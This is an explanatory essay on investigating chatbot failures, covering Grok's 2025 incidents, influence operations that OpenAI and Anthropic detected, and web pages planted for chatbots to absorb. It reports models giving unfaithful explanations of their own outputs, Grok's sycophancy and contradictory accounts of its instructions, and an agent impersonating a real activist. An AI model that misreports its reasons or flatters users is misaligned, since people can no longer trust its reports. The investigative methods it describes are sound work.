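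OpenAI's clean record there is consistent with the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found. They used an endpoint whose name ends in "latest", which suggests that OpenAI updates it along with ChatGPT. A version with a date in its name is better for a replay, although *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that users have no guarantee that the model behind an endpoint stays the same. Continuous monitoring can catch some changes, but an investigator who arrives after the incident should at least run the neutral question and its variants at the same time. If the neutral question no longer produces the claim, the tests can't show what caused it originally.

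#### Causes that interact

Changing one thing at a time works best when the causes act separately. Suppose the chatbot makes the false claim in 60% of answers when its instructions mention filters and the user sounds worried about water, but in 3% otherwise. Removing either the instructions or the worry lowers the rate by 57 points. An investigator who ran only one of these tests would blame the retailer or the customer, depending on whether the test removed the instructions or the worry.

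The investigator should test the combinations. The table above doesn't include a worried user with no system prompt, and the investigator should run that test before ruling out the user's influence. Web retrieval can also interact with instructions. If the chatbot's system prompt has it search the retailer's help pages and one of those pages contains the claim, removing the prompt also removes the claim, even though the prompt doesn't mention water.

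#### Comparison models with similar training

A comparison model is useful only if it doesn't share the fault being tested for. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in assistants from three companies, so a flattering chatbot could look normal beside any of them. Models can share faults because developers train them on much of the same public text, and some have the same base model, as Hermes-3 and Meta's Llama-3.1 Instruct do. If a comparison model makes the claim just as often, the problem isn't unique to one product, but the model under investigation may still have the disposition. Checking the claim against outside evidence avoids treating the average chatbot as the standard of accuracy.

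### Asking the model why it said something

These tests are needed even if the chatbot can explain why it made the claim. Its explanation will usually sound sensible, but Herrewijnen and colleagues call such explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful", where a faithful explanation is one that reflects what actually produced the answer. They argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it produced the answer.

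In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by supplying the cause of an output themselves. They used three open models that write out their reasoning before answering. One of their 50 questions asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and normally over 99% of the lists included Einstein. The researchers inserted an instruction to leave him out into the model's reasoning, for example because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The model usually left him out, and the researchers then asked it why.

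When the planted reason was plausible, like that one, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it 35% of the time, the small Qwen3-8B 14% and the larger Qwen3-235B 71%. When the planted reason was a declared hatred of humans, the rates fell to between 1% and 18%. The models often gave unrelated reasons instead, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher because the scoring was strict. The setup is also artificial, since the reasoning was planted. In a small side test, the researchers put the hint in the user's message instead, and the model attributed the omission to the user's request. Explanations may therefore be more reliable about visible instructions than about other causes.

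Mayne, Kang and colleagues provide the best evidence for these explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They asked 18 models to make judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different case. Seeing the explanation removed 11% to 37% of their prediction errors, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some self-knowledge.

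But 5–15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. An investigator with a single incident can't tell whether the model's explanation is one of the misleading ones. The experiment also didn't test whether models can tell a hidden instruction from a habit from training, which is what the investigator needs to know.

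Researchers also disagree about whether models can inspect their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept to a Claude model's processing, and the model could sometimes report that something had been added. He acknowledged that some apparent introspection is confabulation. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel ran a similar experiment on four open models and added a condition in which only the prompt's text pushed the model toward the concept. The models often reported tampering there too, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual rather than inspecting their own states. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the original Claude model, so it's unclear whether this explanation applies to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field,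 describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed.

For now, a chatbot's explanation of its output is best treated as a lead to check. If it mentions an instruction about water filters, the investigator can look for that instruction and test what happens without it. The wording of the question also matters, because a sycophantic model may well agree if asked, "Did your developers tell you to say that?"

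### When to stop testing

Testing needs to narrow down the cause only enough to choose a response. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o without knowing exactly which training change had caused the flattery, because it knew the new version was at fault. Preventing a repeat would take a fuller explanation.

In the tap-water case, the retailer can delete the sentence about filters, ask the neutral question another 200 times and see whether the share of answers containing the claim falls to around 3%. If it does, there's no need to retrain the model or investigate the customer. Finding out whether the retailer's staff meant to frighten people into buying filters would take their emails and drafts rather than more replays.

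## Applying the tests to Grok's failures in 2025

xAI runs Grok in its own app and on X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns, where anyone can tag the chatbot in a post and get a public reply. Grok's failures of 2025 therefore happened in front of an audience. xAI or Musk explained each of the main ones, and the explanations blamed, in turn, employees, old code, the model and the users. Outsiders could check some of these explanations and had to take others on trust.

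### February: an instruction to ignore certain sources

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February, and users soon found that its answers were unkind to its owner. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) collected examples. Grok called Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation, and when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it put Donald Trump first. Users then noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

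Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed that the line was real. He blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had added the line without asking anyone, Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). xAI removed it once users complained. Babuschkin said that Musk wasn't involved. According to eWeek, he also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and wanted to help, and that code reviewers had missed the change.

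The evidence of where this output came from is unusually clear, because the instruction names its subject and the company confirmed the wording. Outsiders can't tell whether the company wanted the change, since they have only Babuschkin's word that nobody senior approved it. If he is right, this wasn't quite provider-directed slant, but it wasn't misuse by a user either.

The cause of a later change in Grok's answers is less clear. In April, The Decoder asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X, and both answered that it was hard to say, however the reporter phrased the question. xAI maintained that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI had retrained the model or was using some other hidden control. That's plausible, but Grok could also search the web, and its search results may have changed since February. Asking again with search switched off would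 have helped distinguish these explanations.

### May: "white genocide" in answers about baseball

Early on May 14, Grok began bringing up the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC's journalists got similar replies when they tried Grok themselves. The behavior stopped within hours.

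xAI's explanation was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

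The evidence fits this explanation well. Unconnected people got the same message after asking unrelated questions, so the users weren't the source. The abrupt start and stop also suggest a change that someone could make and undo quickly. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, two computer scientists had pointed to the system prompt for this reason before xAI commented. Amplifying a model's internal features can also make it fixate on a topic, as Anthropic showed in 2024 with a version of Claude that kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge, but finding and amplifying the right features takes much more work than adding a sentence to a prompt.

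Grok's explanations contradicted each other. When CNBC asked, Grok denied that anyone had programmed it to promote the theory. In other conversations it said it had instructions to treat the theory as real, and it gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as their text. The second explanation turned out to be closer to xAI's account, but nobody could have known that from the replies alone.

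On May 15, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI attributed this to the same unauthorized change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that an instruction to be skeptical of "mainstream narratives" about South Africa may have affected Grok's answers about other history. This remains a guess, because the evidence for the instruction's wording is the text that Grok gave Tufekci.

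### July 8: three explanations for the antisemitic posts

Musk announced on July 4 that xAI had improved Grok significantly. A few days later, xAI changed the published prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025). On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks for hours and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question" (Maginative, 2025).

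Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the bot had brought back a set of deprecated (that is, outdated) instructions, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran "multiple ablations", removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, which is a form of replay test. They blamed three passages:

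- one describing Grok as blunt and willing to offend "people who are politically correct"
- one telling it to match the tone and language of the post it was answering
- one telling it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the post already contained.

xAI said these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already contained, including hate speech. The company blamed the prompt and said the underlying language model was not the cause, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

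Musk gave two other explanations that week. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which had opened it to manipulation. On July 12 he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both "woke" answers and MechaHitler. He had worked on the system prompt for hours without success, and he blamed "garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the base model produced by pretraining. This conflicted with the company's statement, made within about a day of his, that the model wasn't to blame.

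These explanations call for different fixes. If users manipulated a bot that was too compliant, xAI should train it to resist manipulation and should look for the accounts that baited it. If three old lines caused the failures, deleting them is enough. If the pretraining data caused them, deleting the lines only hides the problem, and xAI needs a better foundation model, which Musk said was on its way.

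All three may be partly right. xAI's account implies that users' posts contributed, since an instruction to reflect a post's tone does little harm in a friendly thread. But baiting can't be the whole explanation, because Engadget reported that Grok made some of the Nazi references without being prompted to.

The case against the model is harder to judge. Ian Bicking, a programmer whose comment appears in Willison's *14 posts tagged "grok"*, thought it credulous to blame a prompt update, because a tweak to the system prompt can't push other models into Nazism. Even if the prompt unlocked the behavior, he argued, this showed that xAI had been looser about safety than its competitors. He didn't report a test, but xAI's account doesn't answer his objection. Ablations can show that Grok wouldn't have written the posts without those lines, but not that the lines would have had the same effect on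 any other model. The lines are now public, so anyone can put them in the system prompts of several companies' models, supply the same hostile threads and compare the replies. If only Grok praised Hitler, that would suggest its training was partly responsible.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the antisemitic posts, and users noticed something odd in the log of its reasoning. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and then answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches before answers on abortion, the First Amendment and immigration.

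Users had in effect begun to vary one thing at a time. A question about the best type of mango didn't trigger a search for Musk. Asking who "one" should support, instead of who "you" support, produced a longer answer with a range of sources and a table of arguments. The behavior also varied between users, and one saw Grok search for its own reported opinions and answer "Palestine", according to *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*.

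Grok 4's system prompt told it to look for sources representing all parties and didn't mention consulting Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it treats his views as a guide to its own. xAI similarly explained that, when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to answer from independent analysis, and also wrote there that "a fix to the underlying model" was in the works.

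Grok's tendency to search for Musk's opinion is the best-documented disposition among the Grok cases. Users with no connection to each other triggered it without asking for his opinion, no known instruction called for it, and xAI itself said the fault was in the model. The search queries are better evidence than the model's stated reasons because they record what Grok did before it answered. Instructions may still have contributed. The published prompt began by telling Grok that xAI had built it, and an investigator could delete those words to see whether the searches became rarer.

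xAI disclosed a second fault at the same time. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found a viral meme about the events of July 8 and answered "MechaHitler". Someone reading only the screenshots would have concluded that the old problem was back. In fact this answer came from web pages, and the remedy was to stop Grok from trusting outside sources about its own identity.

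### The New York Times replay

Political questions gave investigators a better chance to separate the effects of the instructions from those of the model. The New York Times used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives examples. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the early July prompt, which invited politically incorrect answers, it replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

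By July 11, answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData, a site about statistics and charts, quotes the Times, which read this as a sign that there may be limits to how far Musk can alter Grok's behavior. The leftward movement is more surprising because it suggests that a short instruction can have effects its writers didn't plan, whereas no change in the answers on abortion would have suggested that the model was hard to shift.

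The Times also tested Grok's business version, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This comparison is the strongest evidence that the rightward lean came mainly from the system prompt rather than from training.

Still, the test reconstructed Grok's past behavior by using old prompts with the API, so it couldn't capture differences between the chatbot and the API, or any prompt text that xAI hadn't published. But the product that the public used also changed. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that Grok was the only one that had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

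Musk's public statements are unusually direct evidence that the provider wanted this slant. In June, after Grok said that violence from right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Another time, Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", a longstanding concern of his, as New England Public Media (2025) recounted. This is provider-directed slant because the company's owner chose the direction, even though he would call it removing a bias.

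### November: the "adversarial prompting" defense

In November, a few days after xAI released Grok 4.1, the chatbot started praising Musk without restraint. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok ranked him above LeBron James for fitness and above Albert Einstein for intelligence, and said it would have picked him over Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft. Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying absurdly positive things about him. Adversarial prompts are messages designed to make a model misbehave, so he was in effect claiming channel misuse.

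He had a point about some of the posts. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) cites a Rolling Stone report that users were baiting the bot with increasingly absurd match-ups. People also share the funniest screenshots, which makes such behavior look more common than it is.

But when one user asked for the single greatest person in modern history, Grok named Musk, even though the question didn't mention him (MobileSyrup, 2025). The match-ups aren't very adversarial either. Asking whether Musk could beat Mike Tyson in a fight invites a joke but doesn't specify who should win.

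An outsider can test Musk's claim without access to xAI's systems. One test is to put the question about the greatest person to several other chatbots. If they often name Musk too, the cause probably isn't specific to Grok. Another test is to ask Grok the match-up questions with a different billionaire in Musk's place. If that billionaire loses to Tyson and Musk wins, the form of the question isn't the cause.

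Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* compared Grok with ChatGPT 5.1 on a different subject. When a fictional parent wanted to stop an adult child from transitioning, ChatGPT pushed back hard. The article also noted that xAI's own measure of sycophancy had risen from 0.07 for the previous model to 0.19 for Grok 4.1 when it reasons before answering, and to 0.23 when it doesn't. These figures support the suspicion that something had changed in the model. But they don't explain the praise of Musk, because a person who asks an open question about greatness hasn't expressed a view of him for Grok to agree with.

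The praise therefore probably came from xAI's training or instructions. The timing suggests that the 4.1 update was responsible, but an update can change both at once. Perhaps Grok 4's habit of using Musk as a reference point had survived in another form, though there's no direct evidence for that. xAI apparently deleted many of the posts and didn't answer Engadget's questions about them. The deletions also removed the surrounding threads, which an investigator would need to judge how much users had baited Grok.

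### What the published prompts made checkable

xAI deserves some credit here. When it began publishing Grok's prompts in May, it was one of only two major AI companies, among those The Verge checked, that had made system prompts public, according to a repost titled *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. The record let outsiders date changes to the wording and set them against changes in Grok's answers, and it gave the Times something to replay. Researchers used it too. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological bias in chatbots, took Grok 4's published prompt as the baseline for one of its experiments.

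The antisemitic posts showed the weakness of relying on this record. On July 10, Willison guessed that the newly published lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims had caused them. Two days later xAI blamed different lines. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025) that these had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, so a prompt could go live without appearing there. Willison suggested that xAI publish new prompts automatically, but even that might not have caught instructions that arrived through an old code path.

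404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had accidentally exposed other prompts, which contained the instructions for its personas. One persona was a conspiracy theorist designed to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. A user who picks that persona presumably expects conspiracy theories, but anyone who sees only the text could mistake it for Grok's ordinary opinion.

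Even a complete prompt archive wouldn't explain behavior that comes from training, such as Grok 4's searches. Nolan pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) that xAI released the model without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests. By November xAI was publishing such reports, and the sycophancy figures for Grok 4.1 come from one of them.

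### Evidence from 2026

Later tests suggest that Grok's answers to political questions depend on the user's politics. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six companies' systems. The simulated users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed through small talk before asking a political question and pressing twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Grok 4.3 moved toward conservative users' views but gave liberal users centrist answers. The older Grok 3 had accommodated both. Grok also accommodated users on gun control, even though they hadn't revealed any opinion on it.

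A conservative user would experience this as sycophancy, while someone comparing all the conversations would see a slant. Timoneda notes that the average position stayed flat between the two releases, so an audit that reported only an average would have missed the change, as would a replay of one neutral question. The experiment doesn't show whether xAI wanted the asymmetry. Timoneda acknowledges that outsiders usually can't tell which step of training or deployment produced such behavior.

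Readers don't prompt the articles in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 and that its model writes, so adversarial prompting is a poor explanation for any political lean in them. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's sentences about Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signing an abortion law. Grokipedia's sentence opens by calling him "A longstanding pro-life advocate". An automatic classifier put the probability that the author supported conservatives at almost 1 for Grokipedia's sentence and almost 0 for Wikipedia's. One sentence is weak evidence, and the description of DeWine may be fair. But the study also cites earlier research that found Grokipedia's framing further to the right than Wikipedia's and its articles on politicians less neutral.

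xAI has meanwhile begun to treat some of these tendencies as faults to train away. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes using a language model to judge harmful tendencies, including sycophancy and deception, and lowering the training reward for responses that show them. Political lean has received less consistent attention. The chapter on behavior in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which carries the company's newer name, has a section on "epistemic bias". The same chapter in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has one on sycophancy but none on epistemic bias.

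The table gives the best-supported source for each 2025 case. The evidence often supports high confidence about where an output came from but little confidence about who wanted it.

| Incident | What xAI or Musk blamed | Best-supported source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: ignoring sources critical of Musk and Trump | An employee acting without approval | An instruction from inside xAI | High for the instruction, low for who approved it |
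| May: "white genocide" replies | An unauthorized prompt change | An instruction from inside xAI | High for the instruction, low for who wanted it |
| May to July: rightward shift in political answers | Bias in "legacy media", which Musk said he was correcting | Provider-directed slant through the system prompt | High for the prompt, fairly high for intent |
| July 8: antisemitic posts | Outdated instructions (xAI); compliance with users, then training data (Musk) | Instructions that made the model mirror hostile threads | Fairly high for the instructions, low for how much training contributed |
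| July: searches for Musk's opinions | The model's reasoning about its own identity | A disposition, which question wording and search helped to trigger | High |
| November: praise of Musk | Adversarial prompting | xAI's training or instructions, with some baiting by users | Fairly high that users weren't the main source, low for training versus instructions |

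## Tracking human misuse through accounts

Musk blamed adversarial prompting for Grok's praise of him, which is a claim about what particular users typed. Outsiders can test such a claim only by asking the chatbot more questions, but the company can check its own records of prompts, times and account details. OpenAI and Anthropic both search their records for misuse and publish some of what they find. This practice, called account-level threat intelligence, is the most direct way to catch channel misuse.

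### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes four. The investigations followed roughly these steps:

1. A lead arrives. Automatic systems may flag suspicious prompts, outside researchers may send a tip, or a social media company may pass on what it has found. Meta gave OpenAI the lead on a user, probably in Russia, who wrote commentary for African news sites.
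2. Investigators look for other accounts run by the same people. They compare the language of the prompts, the hours of activity and the format of the requests. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, but a script named "fake_news_3.py" made the same request each time, for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions of images.
3. They read the prompts for intent. Anyone running a lawful campaign might ask for 50 political tweets. A user in Kenya also told Claude to make the tweets look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people, which is evidence of deception.
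4. They search the internet for the output. OpenAI found six of the seven tweets from a single prompt on six different X accounts. The prompt came from a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network, but the accounts had no declared connection to it.
5. They judge how far the material spread.
6. They ban the accounts and set up detectors for the operation's habits, in case the same people return.
7. They share indicators, such as web domains, account names and server addresses, with other companies. The Kenyan case began this way, when OpenAI warned Anthropic about people who had come back to ChatGPT after a ban.

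Prompts can also show that a falsehood came from the user rather than the model. Anthropic reports that in an operation tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. The earlier draft shows what the model wrote before the user insisted, much as a replay with neutral wording would. Some operators also identify themselves. Staff of Iranian propaganda institutions used virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, but named their employers and job titles in the conversation.

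A chatbot's text may be a small part of an operation, but it can lead investigators to the rest. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with ChatGPT-written posts promoting the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts. ChatGPT hadn't written any of the site's articles, but OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name. Another article mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". It was probably a machine translation, because Germans call that alliance of red, yellow and green parties the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several related languages.

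### Rating how far an operation spread

Both companies rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. The scale has six categories, and a message's rating rises as it moves to more platforms, reaches real communities and gets into the mainstream media. The table shows how the companies have applied the scale.

| Category | Evidence behind the rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
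| 1 | One platform, with no sign of spread beyond the operation's own circle | Kenyan tweets praising the energy minister |
| 2 | Several platforms, but no sign of spread to real communities | A fake Malaysian news site and about a thousand fake X accounts |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences | The International Burke Institute, at the low end |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry the message | Commentary on African news sites, at the low end |
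| 5 | Politicians comment publicly, in OpenAI's only case so far | The fake think tank in Latin America |

Category 6 is the highest, and none of these operations reached it.

A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. The most popular of the six Rybar tweets had over 150,000 views, and OpenAI put that operation at the top of Category 3. It put the commentary on African news sites in Category 4 because mainstream sites had published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", a scholar who apparently doesn't exist, even though the same user's Facebook pages attracted few followers. The Rybar tweets also suggest that AI writing had little to do with popularity. The least popular tweet had 57 views. It came from the same prompt as the most popular one, but was posted by an account with 827 followers rather than over 600,000.

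The ratings involve judgment, and the companies don't always seem to apply the same standard, so a difference of one category between two cases shouldn't mean much. For example, Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a 3, although it reported no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. That seems closer to the Malaysian operation, which got a 2.

### Seventy fake newsrooms

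On September 11, 2025, apparently independent news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found the Claude account behind them while investigating influence operations in the region. Someone had registered the sites' domains from France over ten weeks that summer and hosted them through a single deployment. This let investigators connect about 70 sites to one account, and they traced the operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency.

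The operator used Claude to write original articles and to rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant for a particular country. Every prompt specified the same data format, exact lengths and three or four internal links, which helped the sites rise in search results. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented reporters. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts added comments. Most of the articles drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic rated the operation a 2.

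The operation sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. This is strong evidence that the slants came from the people running it, because a political bias in the model would tend to push both versions the same way. It also means that asking Claude ordinary questions about these subjects wouldn't have exposed the network.

Anthropic could identify the contractor but not the customers. It suspected that one or more of them had a stake in the Congolese conflict, and pointed to 318 articles about the country as a heavy focus. Those articles were less than 4% of the network's output, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Stronger evidence is that most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts in the first weeks had ties to Congo. This only partly answers who intended the message, since the agency seems to have changed its politics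 to suit whoever was paying.

### An agent that impersonated an activist

LKM's operator used Claude in a fixed routine, but a network supporting the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, gave the model much more freedom. The network used a shared agent named "Viktor" that ran on Claude. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, often using other software.

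According to Anthropic, the operators had the agent clone a real activist's Telegram account and told it in Persian that it was now him. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved. The network also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. At least four of the people running the campaign worked for official media of the MEK's political wing. Anthropic found them through its own investigations and rated the operation a 2 because the material spread through the group's own outlets and supporting accounts.

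This case is harder to classify than a batch of tweets, because the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. The operators had filled its long-term memory with approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection, and one of them had added the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data". People had therefore chosen the message, so this is still channel misuse, although someone who read only the agent's side of a conversation might think that Claude had political sympathies of its own. Investigators can no longer expect to find the intent in the latest prompt, so they have to read the memory files too. They could also rerun some of the conversations with the memory empty to see whether the political content disappears.

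### A think tank that used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork

The Russian operation in Latin America, OpenAI's only Category 5 case, depended less on AI writing than its rating might suggest. OpenAI named it "Dark Clark", according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. The operators appeared to control a think tank called the Social Research Center through an invented person, Mia Clark. The think tank's real employees interviewed regional experts, wrote reports and seem to have produced most of its original content, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT*.

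Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (in Italian) reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to draft internal reports. They also created fake "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which OpenAI found online. OpenAI concluded that in one case the operation fed public tension between Ukraine and Poland. It didn't disclose how many accounts it had banned or who ultimately ran them.

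Internal reports are useful to investigators because they describe work that happened outside the chatbot, but their writers want to impress their bosses. CNA reports that the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to help find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they hadn't been involved. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of their claims. An investigator who trusted the claims in the prompts would have overstated the operation's success.

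At the same time, OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation that used seven invented Western journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The operation reached Category 4. One of the invented journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's public account information placed the account in Iran, according to NDTV. In both operations, much of the reach came from editors and employees who didn't know whom they were helping.

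### What a company's records leave out

These investigations depend on the operator using the company's own service. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, its developer can't see the prompts. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

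OpenAI then found the campaign's hashtag and memes on several websites, mostly with little or no engagement. The user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and the use of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned of this because the user wanted help with editing, and might never have known about the campaign if the user had used a private copy of Qwen instead.

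Operators can also split their work across different companies' models. The user who wrote for African news sites sometimes asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write descriptions of images, and another company's model probably turned them into pictures. A request for a picture of a crowd looks harmless to a company that can't see the invented news story the picture will illustrate. Sharing indicators between companies helps only if someone has already spotted part of the operation.

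Even a complete record of the posts wouldn't show whether they changed anyone's mind. OpenAI (2025) counted some 255,000 YouTube views for one operation's AI newsreader, with no evidence that anyone had shared the videos further. It's unclear how many viewers believed what they heard. The data center campaign's effect is even harder to judge, because many Americans were already worried about their electricity bills. Someone who agreed with one of its posts may have already held that opinion. Measuring persuasion would take surveys or experiments, with a comparison group that hadn't seen the posts.

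Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel misuse cases to publish, so counting them doesn't show how common influence operations are or which countries run the most.

Companies also have interests in what they publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers the data center campaign and a second cluster of accounts that criticized American technology policy. OpenAI linked the second cluster to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. None of the X accounts appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI based the link on their behavior. They reposted the cluster's material, and accounts from both groups once quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours.

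That's reasonable evidence of coordination. OpenAI rated the activity a 1 and acknowledged that the American debate is legitimate, but it needs data centers and benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. Outsiders can inspect the public posts but have to trust OpenAI about the prompts.

### Pages written for chatbots to absorb

People can influence a chatbot's answers without opening an account. If they publish a claim on enough web pages, the chatbot may find it in a search, or a developer may collect it as training data. This tactic is known as LLM (large language model) grooming. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes it as a Kremlin-backed group of about 150 news sites run from Moscow. The network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, repeating falsehoods from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.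 Sadeghi argues that its purpose is to dominate search engines and infect AI models rather than to reach human readers.

Investigators have no prompts to establish that purpose, so they have to infer it from the sites and from propagandists' public statements. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, a Kremlin propagandist, said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but it didn't come from the people who run Pravda.

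The most widely quoted measurements come from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news and employs Sadeghi as an editor. Its analysts question ten leading chatbots about false claims from its database, posing as users such as a voter or a concerned parent. In July 2024, the chatbots repeated claims from Storm-1516, another Russian operation, 31.75% of the time. In March 2025, they repeated claims from the Pravda network one-third of the time, often citing its articles.

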